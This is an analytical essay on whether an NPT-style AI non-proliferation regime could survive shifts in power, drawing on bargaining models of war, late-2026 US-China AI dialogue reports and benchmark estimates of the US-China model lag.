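# Whether international AI agreements can survive a shift in the balance of power

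## What NPT+ is, and why a shift in power puts it in doubt

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states accept rules on who may build or use advanced AI systems, and under what conditions. The agreement has to suit the balance of power (the distribution of military and economic strength among states) when the parties sign, and it also has to last. AI may itself change the balance of power, so terms that every strong state finds tolerable at signing could look like a bad deal to some of them a few years later. Arms control has long had this problem, and one proposal for AI has it too because it takes a nuclear treaty as its model.

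### The nuclear bargain and its AI counterpart

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its parties into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states, and no other country can join them. The rest promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. In return they receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. The five also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty set no date for it and they still have their arsenals.

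*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sketches a regime for AI on this pattern, called NPT+. A club of a few major powers would keep the most advanced AI and continue to compete with one another within limits. Club members would work together to stop the technology from spreading beyond them. They would also settle agreements or norms on how they may use it, which the plus sign stands for. Finally, they would compensate the states that go without, as the nuclear powers do with reactors and know-how.

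For AI, the compensation could take a form that nuclear technology never allowed. A state outside the club could use a model running on a member's servers without holding the model or the chips. Whether that would satisfy such a state depends on how much of AI's economic value it can get from remote access. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as an open question, and they concede that a regime that rations chips may be impossible to build if ordinary economies turn out to need the same chips as advanced AI.

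An NPT+ regime could begin without a treaty. One state can run a non-proliferation policy alone, as the United States does when it restricts exports of advanced chips and threatens to cut offending firms off from American chip-design software. (The paper attributes these controls to the Chips Act, but the Commerce Department issues them under separate export law.) A group of states can also act informally. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exchange information and police transfers of weapons and weapon precursors to outsiders without a treaty. A treaty does more, because it also places duties on the excluded states and means that a breach damages a government's reputation, but it is much harder to get. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for such treaties, and its predecessors produced a major agreement every few years for decades, and then none for more than 25 years.

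### Why strong states might accept it

The main argument for NPT+ is political, since it lets the leading states keep what they have and protects their lead by restricting everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect great powers to support it more readily than a cap on AI development, which would require them to give something up. Member states can sometimes proceed without the consent of the states they exclude, as exporters of missile technology have done.

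Cheating also matters less. A tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first did, so the club can survive a single breach. On this account, major powers prefer agreements whose sudden collapse would not leave them at a decisive disadvantage. A club member whose rival withdraws still has its own laboratories and chips.

Great powers dislike inspection and have mostly avoided it. The IAEA's intrusive checks fall on states outside the nuclear club. Great powers could be even more reluctant to allow inspection of AI because it overlaps with cyber weapons. Unlike artillery shells, software exploits lose most of their value once a rival knows what they are, so an inspector can't list them without spoiling them. NPT+ largely avoids this difficulty because its members need to track goods that cross borders, which is less invasive than watching what happens inside a laboratory.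 When something does leak, there are few suspects. Members might have to disclose little more to each other than their military doctrines.

The last argument is precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed the arms control treaties concluded since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't qualify, because its leading signatories already had a better substitute in nuclear weapons and left verification out of the text. Non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral option for which the paper finds a strong historical precedent.

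All of this concerns whether states could agree to NPT+, which is a separate question from whether it would make anyone safe. The paper says NPT+ would be sufficient only if the risks of further progress level off. It says NPT+ may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, but it does not rank NPT+ first overall and says it is "too soon to tell" which regime is most feasible.

The NPT is also a narrow precedent. According to the paper, it worked because the United States gave non-proliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe and holding the Cold War balance. The major powers protected states that complied, threatened states that did not, and for part of the period divided much of the world into spheres of influence. This history shows that a non-proliferation regime can last when two superpowers both want it to, but not that it can last under any distribution of power.

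The alternatives to NPT+ are verifiable limits, an international monopoly, and hegemony. Verifiable limits are caps on AI development that also apply to the leading states, with inspection or technical monitoring to check compliance. Under an international monopoly, only one international body develops the most advanced AI, an idea that goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for atomic energy. Hegemony results if one state pulls so far ahead, through economies of scale or by locking in a temporary advantage, that nobody can compete with it. Great powers fear that rivals will cheat on limits or capture a monopoly, and under hegemony other states depend on the dominant state's restraint. An eventual regime could combine elements of several of these approaches.

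### Two ways for a regime to age

NPT+ is attractive to strong states because it preserves the existing ranking of power. If that ranking changes after the agreement is signed, the regime would still reflect the old one, and it is unclear which states would still want to uphold it. To remain viable, NPT+ would need dynamic stability, which is the capacity to keep its members' support as technology and relative power change.

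There are two quite different ways in which it might fail.

When relative power changes, an outsider may grow strong enough to demand membership, or a member may pull so far ahead of the others that it no longer sees a benefit in belonging. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a mechanism that makes the second case likely. A state that does not know whether it will win a technology race has reason to favour rules that limit the race and soften the outcome for the losers. As it grows more confident of winning, it will want fewer rules, or only those that keep others out. On this view, support for an agreement depends partly on states not knowing who is ahead, and this uncertainty tends to fade over time.

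The decline of a powerful state can do similar damage. States that gave up the option of nuclear weapons relied on stronger states to protect them, and the paper names Ukraine as a country that may press for such weapons as the old security structure decays. Even a welcome change in power can weaken a regime. During the Cold War, Western states ran a strict system of export controls called CoCom. When the Cold War ended, the threat shrank, sellers wanted their markets back, and the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom.

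A regime can also age because evasion becomes easier, even though the ranking of its members may not have changed and they may all still want the regime. An AI non-proliferation regime would depend heavily on two facts: training an advanced system takes a great deal of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI systems), and the chips come through a narrow supply chain. A single company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips currently require. Control over that chain is less useful if a state such as China learns to make comparable chips on its own, or if other firms write design software to replace the American products. The remaining inputs are harder to guard in any case, because algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, and running a finished model takes far less compute than training one.

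These are separate problems. When relative power changes, the parties can usually still see who is complying, but some of them no longer like the terms. A new division of rights and benefits might win them back. When evasion becomes easier, the parties may still like the terms but be unable to hold one another to them, and new terms will not help much without better monitoring or tighter limits.

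The two can reinforce each other, since an outsider that easily evades the rules for long enough becomes a power in its own right. But they can also move in opposite directions. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a world in which AI generates insights that compound, so whoever leads keeps extending the lead. The gap in power widens, but each year an outsider needs longer for a breakout, a dash to build what the agreement forbids before others can respond. Such a regime might be easy to police, but its weaker members would have growing reason to fear the strongest one.

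### What existed in late 2026

Governments have not negotiated an NPT+ regime for AI. By November 2026, the two states that any such regime would surely include had gone no further than agreeing to talk.

China's commerce ministry says the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China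 describes that meeting as the next round of dialogue, while the United States describes it as the first.

The incident channel was still mostly a plan. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House announcement, noted that the channel had no starting date and that neither side had said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, also pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

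It is unconfirmed whether the November exchange took place. The presidents met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue itself is a separate event. A report from Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says both governments confirmed 27 November as its date, and a commentary of 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still discussed it as a future event.

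Shenzhen did produce something like a norm of use, but it is a weak basis for the second component of NPT+. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. In the Chinese account of the meeting, which is vaguer, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control.

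The first component, restricted spread, exists only as US restrictions on China, whereas an NPT+ regime would need the two countries to guard the technology jointly against third parties. Washington already limits which processors Chinese buyers may purchase. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

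The dialogue includes nothing like the third component, compensation for those outside, and the two governments disagree about who should have a say. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump has declared that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

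Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA quoted, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship will allow. He reasons that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore has reason to expect better terms later, which makes this a difficult time to propose an agreement that would preserve the current ranking.

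## Why a shift in power can break an agreement both sides prefer

A state that expects to be stronger in a few years has an obvious reason to delay signing an agreement. It is less clear why a shift in power would break an agreement that both sides prefer to keep, since they could adjust the terms to fit the new balance. Political scientists found an answer while studying war, where the same puzzle arises with more at stake.

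### Why a deal better than fighting exists

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle that states fight wars even though they know beforehand that wars are costly. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p, B takes all of it otherwise, and the war costs them c_A and c_B respectively. The expected value of fighting is then p − c_A for A and 1 − p − c_B for B. A does better than war with any share above p − c_A, and B does better than war as long as A's share is below p + c_B. Any division between those two points is better than war for both sides, and such divisions always exist because both costs are above zero.

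In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so each can expect $30 without a deal. This amount is the player's outside option. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The balance of power determines which deals both players will accept. If one player's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, that player will hold out for at least $50 instead of $30, but the other will now settle for $10, so the range of acceptable deals is as wide as before. Inequality between states therefore doesn't explain war, and neither does a change in the balance of power, as long as the terms can change with it.

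Fearon assumed that states dislike gambling with territory and can divide whatever they are fighting over. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a settlement both sides prefer to war exists even without either assumption. Two states can't divide a throne, for example, but they could avoid fighting by drawing lots for it, with each state's odds matching its chance of winning a war. However, the loser of the draw may then prefer to fight rather than hand over the throne.

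Rational states may still fail to reach the deal because they disagree about who would win. In the $100 game, two players who are both sure of victory will each hold out for $80. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, before which Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct the Russian view without revealing how it planned to fight. If Chris McGuire is right that the United States and China both have reason to expect better terms on AI later, they have a similar problem, because they can't both become stronger relative to each other.

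A state has a commitment problem if it cannot credibly promise today to honour a bargain that it will later be strong enough to break. This problem can lead two states to war even when both correctly judge the present balance of power, how it will change, and which deals would be better for both than war.

### A worked example

In a simple example, two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 now and again later, for a total of 2. B is the rising state, so A would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later. War reduces A's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. In each period, B offers A a share of the prize, and A either accepts or goes to war.

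If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the entire prize now, which is worth 1. Later, fighting would get A only 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.2, so B will offer 0.2 and A will accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, which is less than A expects from fighting now, so A fights.

Both states would have preferred some deals to war. If B gave A 0.68 in each period, A would get 1.36 in total, compared with 1.3 from war. B would keep 0.64, compared with 0.6 minus its own costs from war. But the deal would require B to give A 0.68 in the second period, when 0.2 would be enough to satisfy A. A can foresee this, and no promise B makes now can remove its later incentive to give less.

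With a smaller shift, the peace holds. If A's later chance of winning is 0.5, its threat to fight later is worth 0.4, so peace can give it up to 1.4 in total, and B can keep A from fighting by offering 0.9 now and 0.4 later. A fights if its later chance of winning is below 0.4. A's own cost of war doesn't affect this threshold, because it lowers A's payoff from fighting now and its bargaining power later by the same amount. Equivalently, A fights if B's chance of winning more than doubles, from 0.3 to above 0.6.

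### Powell's general condition

Powell states the rule for two states, numbered 1 and 2, and a prize, or "pie", of size 1 that arrives in every period without end. State 1 is the rising state. Both states value the next pie at δ times the present one, where δ is a little below 1, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) is what state 1 could secure by force from time t onwards, after the costs of fighting, and M₂(t) is the equivalent for state 2.

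To prevent a war, state 1 must offer state 2 at least M₂(t). It can give up the whole of the present pie, worth 1. From the future it can credibly promise only what remains after it has taken M₁(t+1), because it would never settle for less than it could win by force. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. State 2 fights if M₂(t) is larger than that, and rearranging the terms gives

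δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is everything there is to share minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than this surplus. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size, because if the same rise takes many periods, each step may stay below the surplus.

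The condition is sufficient for a breakdown but not necessary, and the worked example doesn't meet it. If war also costs B 0.1, the surplus is 0.2, while B's power grows by only 0.1 between the periods. War still breaks out because B makes all the offers and so keeps the whole later surplus. If A could make the later offer, it would demand 0.4 instead of accepting 0.2, and it would have no reason to fight.

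| A's later chance of winning | A's payoff from war now | A's best peace if B makes the later offer | A's best peace if A makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the bottom row, the shift is so large that A fights no matter who makes the offers, and Powell's condition does hold (0.3 against 0.2). In the middle row, a rule giving the declining state more say over later terms would be enough to keep the peace.

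The size of the shift needed to break an agreement also depends on how much war would destroy. If war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the states care about the future nearly as much as the present, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. An increase of about 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but about 43 points are needed if it destroys three tenths. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 1.

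In Fearon's own version, war causes a one-off loss. Patient states give this little weight against a prize that lasts forever, so almost any permanent shift in power can make them fight. Powell thinks a lasting loss is perhaps the more natural assumption. Anyone who applies these models to AI has to choose between the two assumptions, and the choice greatly affects how large a shift an agreement can survive.

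As Fearon stresses, the declining state in both versions fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not because it expects an attack. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to give way. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

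### From wars to agreements

The same reasoning applies to an agreement, with leaving in place of fighting. Each party stays only while membership is worth at least as much to it as its outside option, which might be an open race, a rival pact, sabotage or war. A shift in power changes both sides' outside options. The rising party could now do better outside, so the terms it signed no longer satisfy it. The declining party can expect less outside, and it would have to accept worse terms each year. If it looks ahead, it may leave early, while leaving is still worth something. The declining party may therefore be the one that breaks the agreement, and it may do so while the terms still look fair to everyone.

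Powell's model doesn't fully carry over to AI agreements, because war in the model permanently decides who gets the whole stream of prizes, while leaving an agreement often has no such lasting effect. If a declining state quits an AI agreement and its rival keeps gaining, the state loses the benefits of membership and ends up just as weak as if it had stayed. It would have done better to stay and accept worse terms. Early exit makes sense only if it achieves something lasting, such as a lead in AI that the rival can't close, or damage that stops the rival's rise. The danger a shift poses to an agreement therefore depends on what lasting advantage a party could gain by acting now.

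Some concessions make the problem worse because they strengthen the state that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use his new position to demand more. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which two states can keep adjusting without a war if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. War becomes a risk when a concession makes the balance jump, as control of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, where war destroys part of what the states are disputing, a jump guarantees war only if it is fairly large.

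This affects the compensation that NPT+ would offer to excluded states. Advanced chips add to the recipient's power and are hard to take back. Access to a model on someone else's servers adds less power, and the supplier can end it. Model access is therefore safer for the supplier to offer, but worth less to a state that doubts the supplier will keep its word.

An agreement may fail even without a shift in power if staying in it is expensive enough. Powell points out that deterring a rival costs something every year, whereas defeating it might end the expense. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. A member of an AI agreement bears a milder form of this burden if it feels obliged to keep a large programme in reserve in case the others race ahead, and this makes membership less valuable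 to it.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

So far, we have assumed that the two states can't influence the shift in power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that states can often negotiate over it. If A fears B's future strength, B can offer to give some of it up.

He first sets up a two-period game much like the worked example, and it yields the same doubling rule if neither side discounts the future. He then lets the two sides also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war. In this version war never occurs, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

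In the example, B could limit its own rise so that A's later chance of winning is 0.4 instead of 0.3. B would then give A the whole prize now and 0.3 later. A would receive 1.3, as much as from war. B would keep 0.7, more than it could get from war, so it gains by limiting its rise. B would not have to promise to be generous in the second period, because it would be too weak to get away with offering less than 0.3.

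Chadefaux finds that states have done this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the rebuilt French navy to two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, the powers restored the balance by dividing up Poland in 1772, which shows that such bargains can harm third parties. In 1951, France and West Germany joined others in placing their coal and steel industries under a common authority. This let Germany's economy grow while giving France early warning if Germany began to use that growth to build arms.

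Chadefaux suspects that such cases are more common than they look, because states often restrain themselves quietly before anyone needs to negotiate. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test, since a long peace would seem to support it whether or not any state had held back.

The objection is strong in the case of AI. An agreement that limits AI development is itself a bargain over how far power shifts, so it could in principle remove the commitment problem instead of merely surviving it. NPT+ would remove the problem only in part, because the balance of power among the club's own members could still change substantially.

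Chadefaux also lists the conditions under which his solution fails, and several of them describe AI rather well.

A state can't give up its scientists' knowledge the way it can scrap ships. Chadefaux answers that knowledge and skill matter mostly in combination with material assets, so limiting the assets is enough. For AI the asset would be compute, so his answer depends on whether powerful AI will keep needing a lot of it.

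Power may also come in large, indivisible steps, as with a first nuclear weapon. A rising state then has to give up either too little power to satisfy its rival or so much that it becomes the vulnerable one itself.

The most serious difficulty is that the same assets often produce both wealth and power. In Chadefaux's example, China might not be willing to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. When he includes this overlap in the model, war becomes possible again, particularly if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does. Chips used for research, business and weapons fit this case much better than battleships do.

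Concessions to one rival can also weaken a state against others, and leaders may be unable to win support for them at home. After Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval limitation treaty in 1930, which many on the right and in the army saw as treason, someone tried to assassinate him. A leader's successor may also abandon the concessions.

A further condition in Chadefaux's model is that a transfer of resources stays in force until the next round of bargaining. A state that has dismantled its chips needs time to replace them, so it has limited its future power. If it only promises to leave them idle, it can switch them back on at once, so its rival must again rely on a promise about future behaviour, which was the original problem.

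### When a state chooses to rise

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) make a related objection in *Known Unknowns*. Power often shifts because a state invests in weapons, which takes time to pay off. If a rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, the state doesn't invest, because doing so would only bring on a war. If the rival would rather live with the new weapons than fight, power shifts peacefully. Preventive war therefore happens only when the rival is unsure whether the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was based on suspicion of weapons programmes that did not exist.

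The worked example gives the same result if B causes its own rise by arming. Suppose A can see what B is building. If B arms, A attacks, and B can expect a total of less than 0.6 over the two periods. If B refrains, A's chance of winning stays at 0.7 in both periods. B can keep the peace by giving A 0.7 now and 0.6 later, which leaves B with a total of 0.7, so B refrains.

Now suppose A can't see whether B is arming. B could accept the same arrangement, arm in secret, and offer A only 0.2 in the second period instead of 0.6. B would gain 0.4, minus the cost of arming. A knows this, so it has little reason to believe B's assurances and may attack even if B has kept its word.

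This weakens the case that fast-growing power by itself leads to war, but it is only limited reassurance about AI, where the uncertainty is likely to exist. Satellites can find large data centres, and analysts can estimate their capacity. Outsiders have a much harder time telling what runs in them, or how good a developer's unreleased models are. Even the builder may not know how much power its next system will bring. A government may also want the data centres for its economy, and a rival that threatens to attack them would then be asking it to give up growth as well as weapons.

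Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests making the investment visible. Monitoring would let states deter a secret build-up and would spare innocent states from attack. It can't solve the whole problem, though. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned that Hitler was someone it would not satisfy. If the underlying problem is commitment, an inspection that confirms a rival is about to pull far ahead could hasten the breakdown.

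### Why later retaliation may not be enough

International agreements have no police to enforce them, so they usually depend on reciprocity. A party that cheats gains something now, but the others stop cooperating, and over time the cheater loses more than it gained. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move.

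Reciprocity works only if the victim of a betrayal can retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than face a fair gunfight. Tit-for-tat can't help them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim of a single betrayal may not survive to retaliate.

A violation of an arms treaty has usually been less final than that. If a state secretly builds extra missiles, the others can build more too. AI might differ if a single successful breakout gave a state a lead that nobody could later close. Suppose that cheating brings an immediate gain g, and that with probability q it also puts the cheater beyond retaliation, in a position worth V. If the breakout falls short, retaliation costs the cheater L. Cheating then pays when

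g + qV > (1 − q)L

If q, the chance that cheating puts a party beyond retaliation, is zero, the agreement rests on ordinary reciprocity, and cheating is worthwhile only if the gain g is larger than the later loss L. With illustrative values of 1 for g, 10 for L and 100 for a position beyond retaliation, cheating becomes worthwhile once q exceeds about 8 per cent. An agreement could therefore fail even though every party thinks a breakout would probably not succeed. Hardware that blocked forbidden training would help by lowering q.

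If several parties could break out, each also has to worry that another will do so first. Powell shows that this is another form of the commitment problem, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to move first. Suppose attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, being attacked lowers it by f, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize. No division of the prize is safe from attack if 2f(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, an f of about 6 percentage points is enough.

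Fearon doubts that leaders have ever faced this problem in its pure form. Even in July 1914, when European governments held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they had until then been at peace with the same weapons. This is a good reason to discount the danger when technology isn't changing, but a weaker one for AI, because a new system might create the advantage suddenly. How suddenly depends on the speed of AI progress.

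### The argument about superintelligence

These models lead fairly directly to the argument that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cause a war. The first state to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no coalition could constrain it. This advantage might come from runaway economic growth, new weapons, or a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. The state's earlier promises would then no longer bind it. Its rivals might happily accept a share of the new wealth if they could count on receiving it, but they can't, so they have a reason to attack before the system is finished. Such a war would be preventive in Fearon's terms, because its purpose is to stop a rival's rise, although people often call it pre-emptive.

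The logic is sound, but the premises have weak points, above all the claim that building superintelligence first would probably bring a decisive advantage. The bargaining models show what would follow from that claim but provide no evidence for it. If several states advanced together, or if the advantage built up slowly, the shift in any one period might be small enough to bargain over.

A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than half of what is at stake, and by Powell's formula no shift in power would then make fighting worthwhile. A state that believed its rival's advantage would end its own independence might not reason this way, but the formula is still a reason not to predict war from the size of the shift alone. Sabotage is easier to imagine because it is less destructive. But it also secures a much less lasting advantage, because the victim can rebuild a wrecked data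 centre and will guard the next one better.

The argument also assumes that rivals can see the shift coming. In Fearon's and Powell's models, everyone knows how far the balance will move and when. Governments don't know this about AI. A government that doubts superintelligence is near won't start a war to prevent it, but one that wrongly thinks its rival is close might. The argument leaves out bargaining over the shift as well. Two states that both fear a preventive war could agree to slow AI development if each could check that the other was complying.

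Some proposed remedies, such as better lie detection, don't address this problem. Lie detection might show that a leader sincerely intends to honour a treaty. But the states in Fearon's model already understand each other's motives perfectly and still fight, because a leader who is sincere today will face different temptations once the balance of power has shifted. An AI system that refused to help its own government overpower other countries would address the problem more directly, since it would limit what the stronger state could do. Other governments would still have to verify that the refusal was real and that the system's owner could not train it away.

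## How fast AI can shift the balance, and whether the shift levels off

In the bargaining models, an agreement can survive a large shift in power if the shift is slow enough for the parties to keep adjusting the terms. How quickly AI could shift the balance can be partly measured. Three shifts matter for an NPT+ regime: one member of the club may pull ahead, a lagging member may catch up, or a state outside the club may become able to run or build advanced AI.

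The gap between the best American and Chinese models shows whether the leader is pulling away or its rival is closing in. For other states, the lag of open-weight models behind the best models is a better guide, because developers publish the weights of these models (the numbers that training produces), and any state with enough chips can download and run them. Shares of compute indicate who has enough to train more advanced models, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency indicate how much compute a latecomer needs.

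When a Chinese developer catches up with the American leaders, the technology usually spreads to everyone else at about the same time. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American ones remain closed, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A club that included China would have to end these open releases.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

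Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, the best Chinese model trailed the leading American one by an average of seven months. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and it reached 14 because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

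A lag defined this way drops on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one, so a single release is weak evidence of the trend.

In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it was about eight months behind American systems. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched American systems that were about two months old. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model trailed most on unfamiliar material. It scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished software test.

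CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two in the race, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows China falling further behind. The Decoder notes that the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking firm, also shows China behind, but by a fairly steady margin.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one comparison of front-end coding. Axios covered the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

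Autumn measurements of the gap between the best Chinese and American models differed mostly because they used different tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below the best American model's 65. Bloomberg used a benchmark on which the leading models scored 81.1 and 83.4, and two models that both answer most questions correctly have little room to differ in score. Converting a percentage gap into months also requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise.

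A lag of seven or eight months is therefore a reasonable central estimate up to spring 2026, but the lag may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months.

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to late May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. The estimate is generous because it counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

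Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems. The average difference in scores, 8 points, supports this. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Cyber capabilities matter more directly to the military balance. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the institute used 70 tests of narrow skills, and that the gap was somewhat longer when a model had to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. The longer tests look more like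 what a hostile state would want to do, so the narrow tests probably understate how far behind the open-weight models are.

The trend for outsiders is unclear, because the British cyber tests show a narrowing gap in 2026 and Epoch's general index shows a slightly wider one. Even so, a state with no AI industry of its own can expect to download something comparable to a closed model within about six months to a year, as long as someone keeps publishing the weights.

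### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures time, while the balance of power depends on what each side can do. The two can move differently.

Suppose some measured ability doubles every seven months, and one country is always seven months behind another. The leader is then always twice as capable. If the ability starts doubling every four months, the same seven-month lag makes the leader 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as capable.

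| Lag | Leader's advantage if ability doubles every 7 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |

If progress speeds up, the follower can shorten its lag and still have less ability relative to the leader. In the table, a country that cuts its lag from seven months to five during such a speedup goes from half the leader's ability to about 42% of it.

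AI progress has sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and Epoch notes a similar but smaller acceleration that year in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If China had stayed exactly seven months behind, the gap in index points would still have nearly doubled.

CAISI's scale is easier to interpret than index points because each 400-point increase in a model's score multiplies its odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

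That is a large difference in reliability for a lag of eight months. It would matter most in work with many steps, where one failure spoils the rest. If each step succeeds or fails independently, a chain of ten such tasks would succeed about half the time with the American model and one time in a thousand with the Chinese one.

### Compute, chips and export controls

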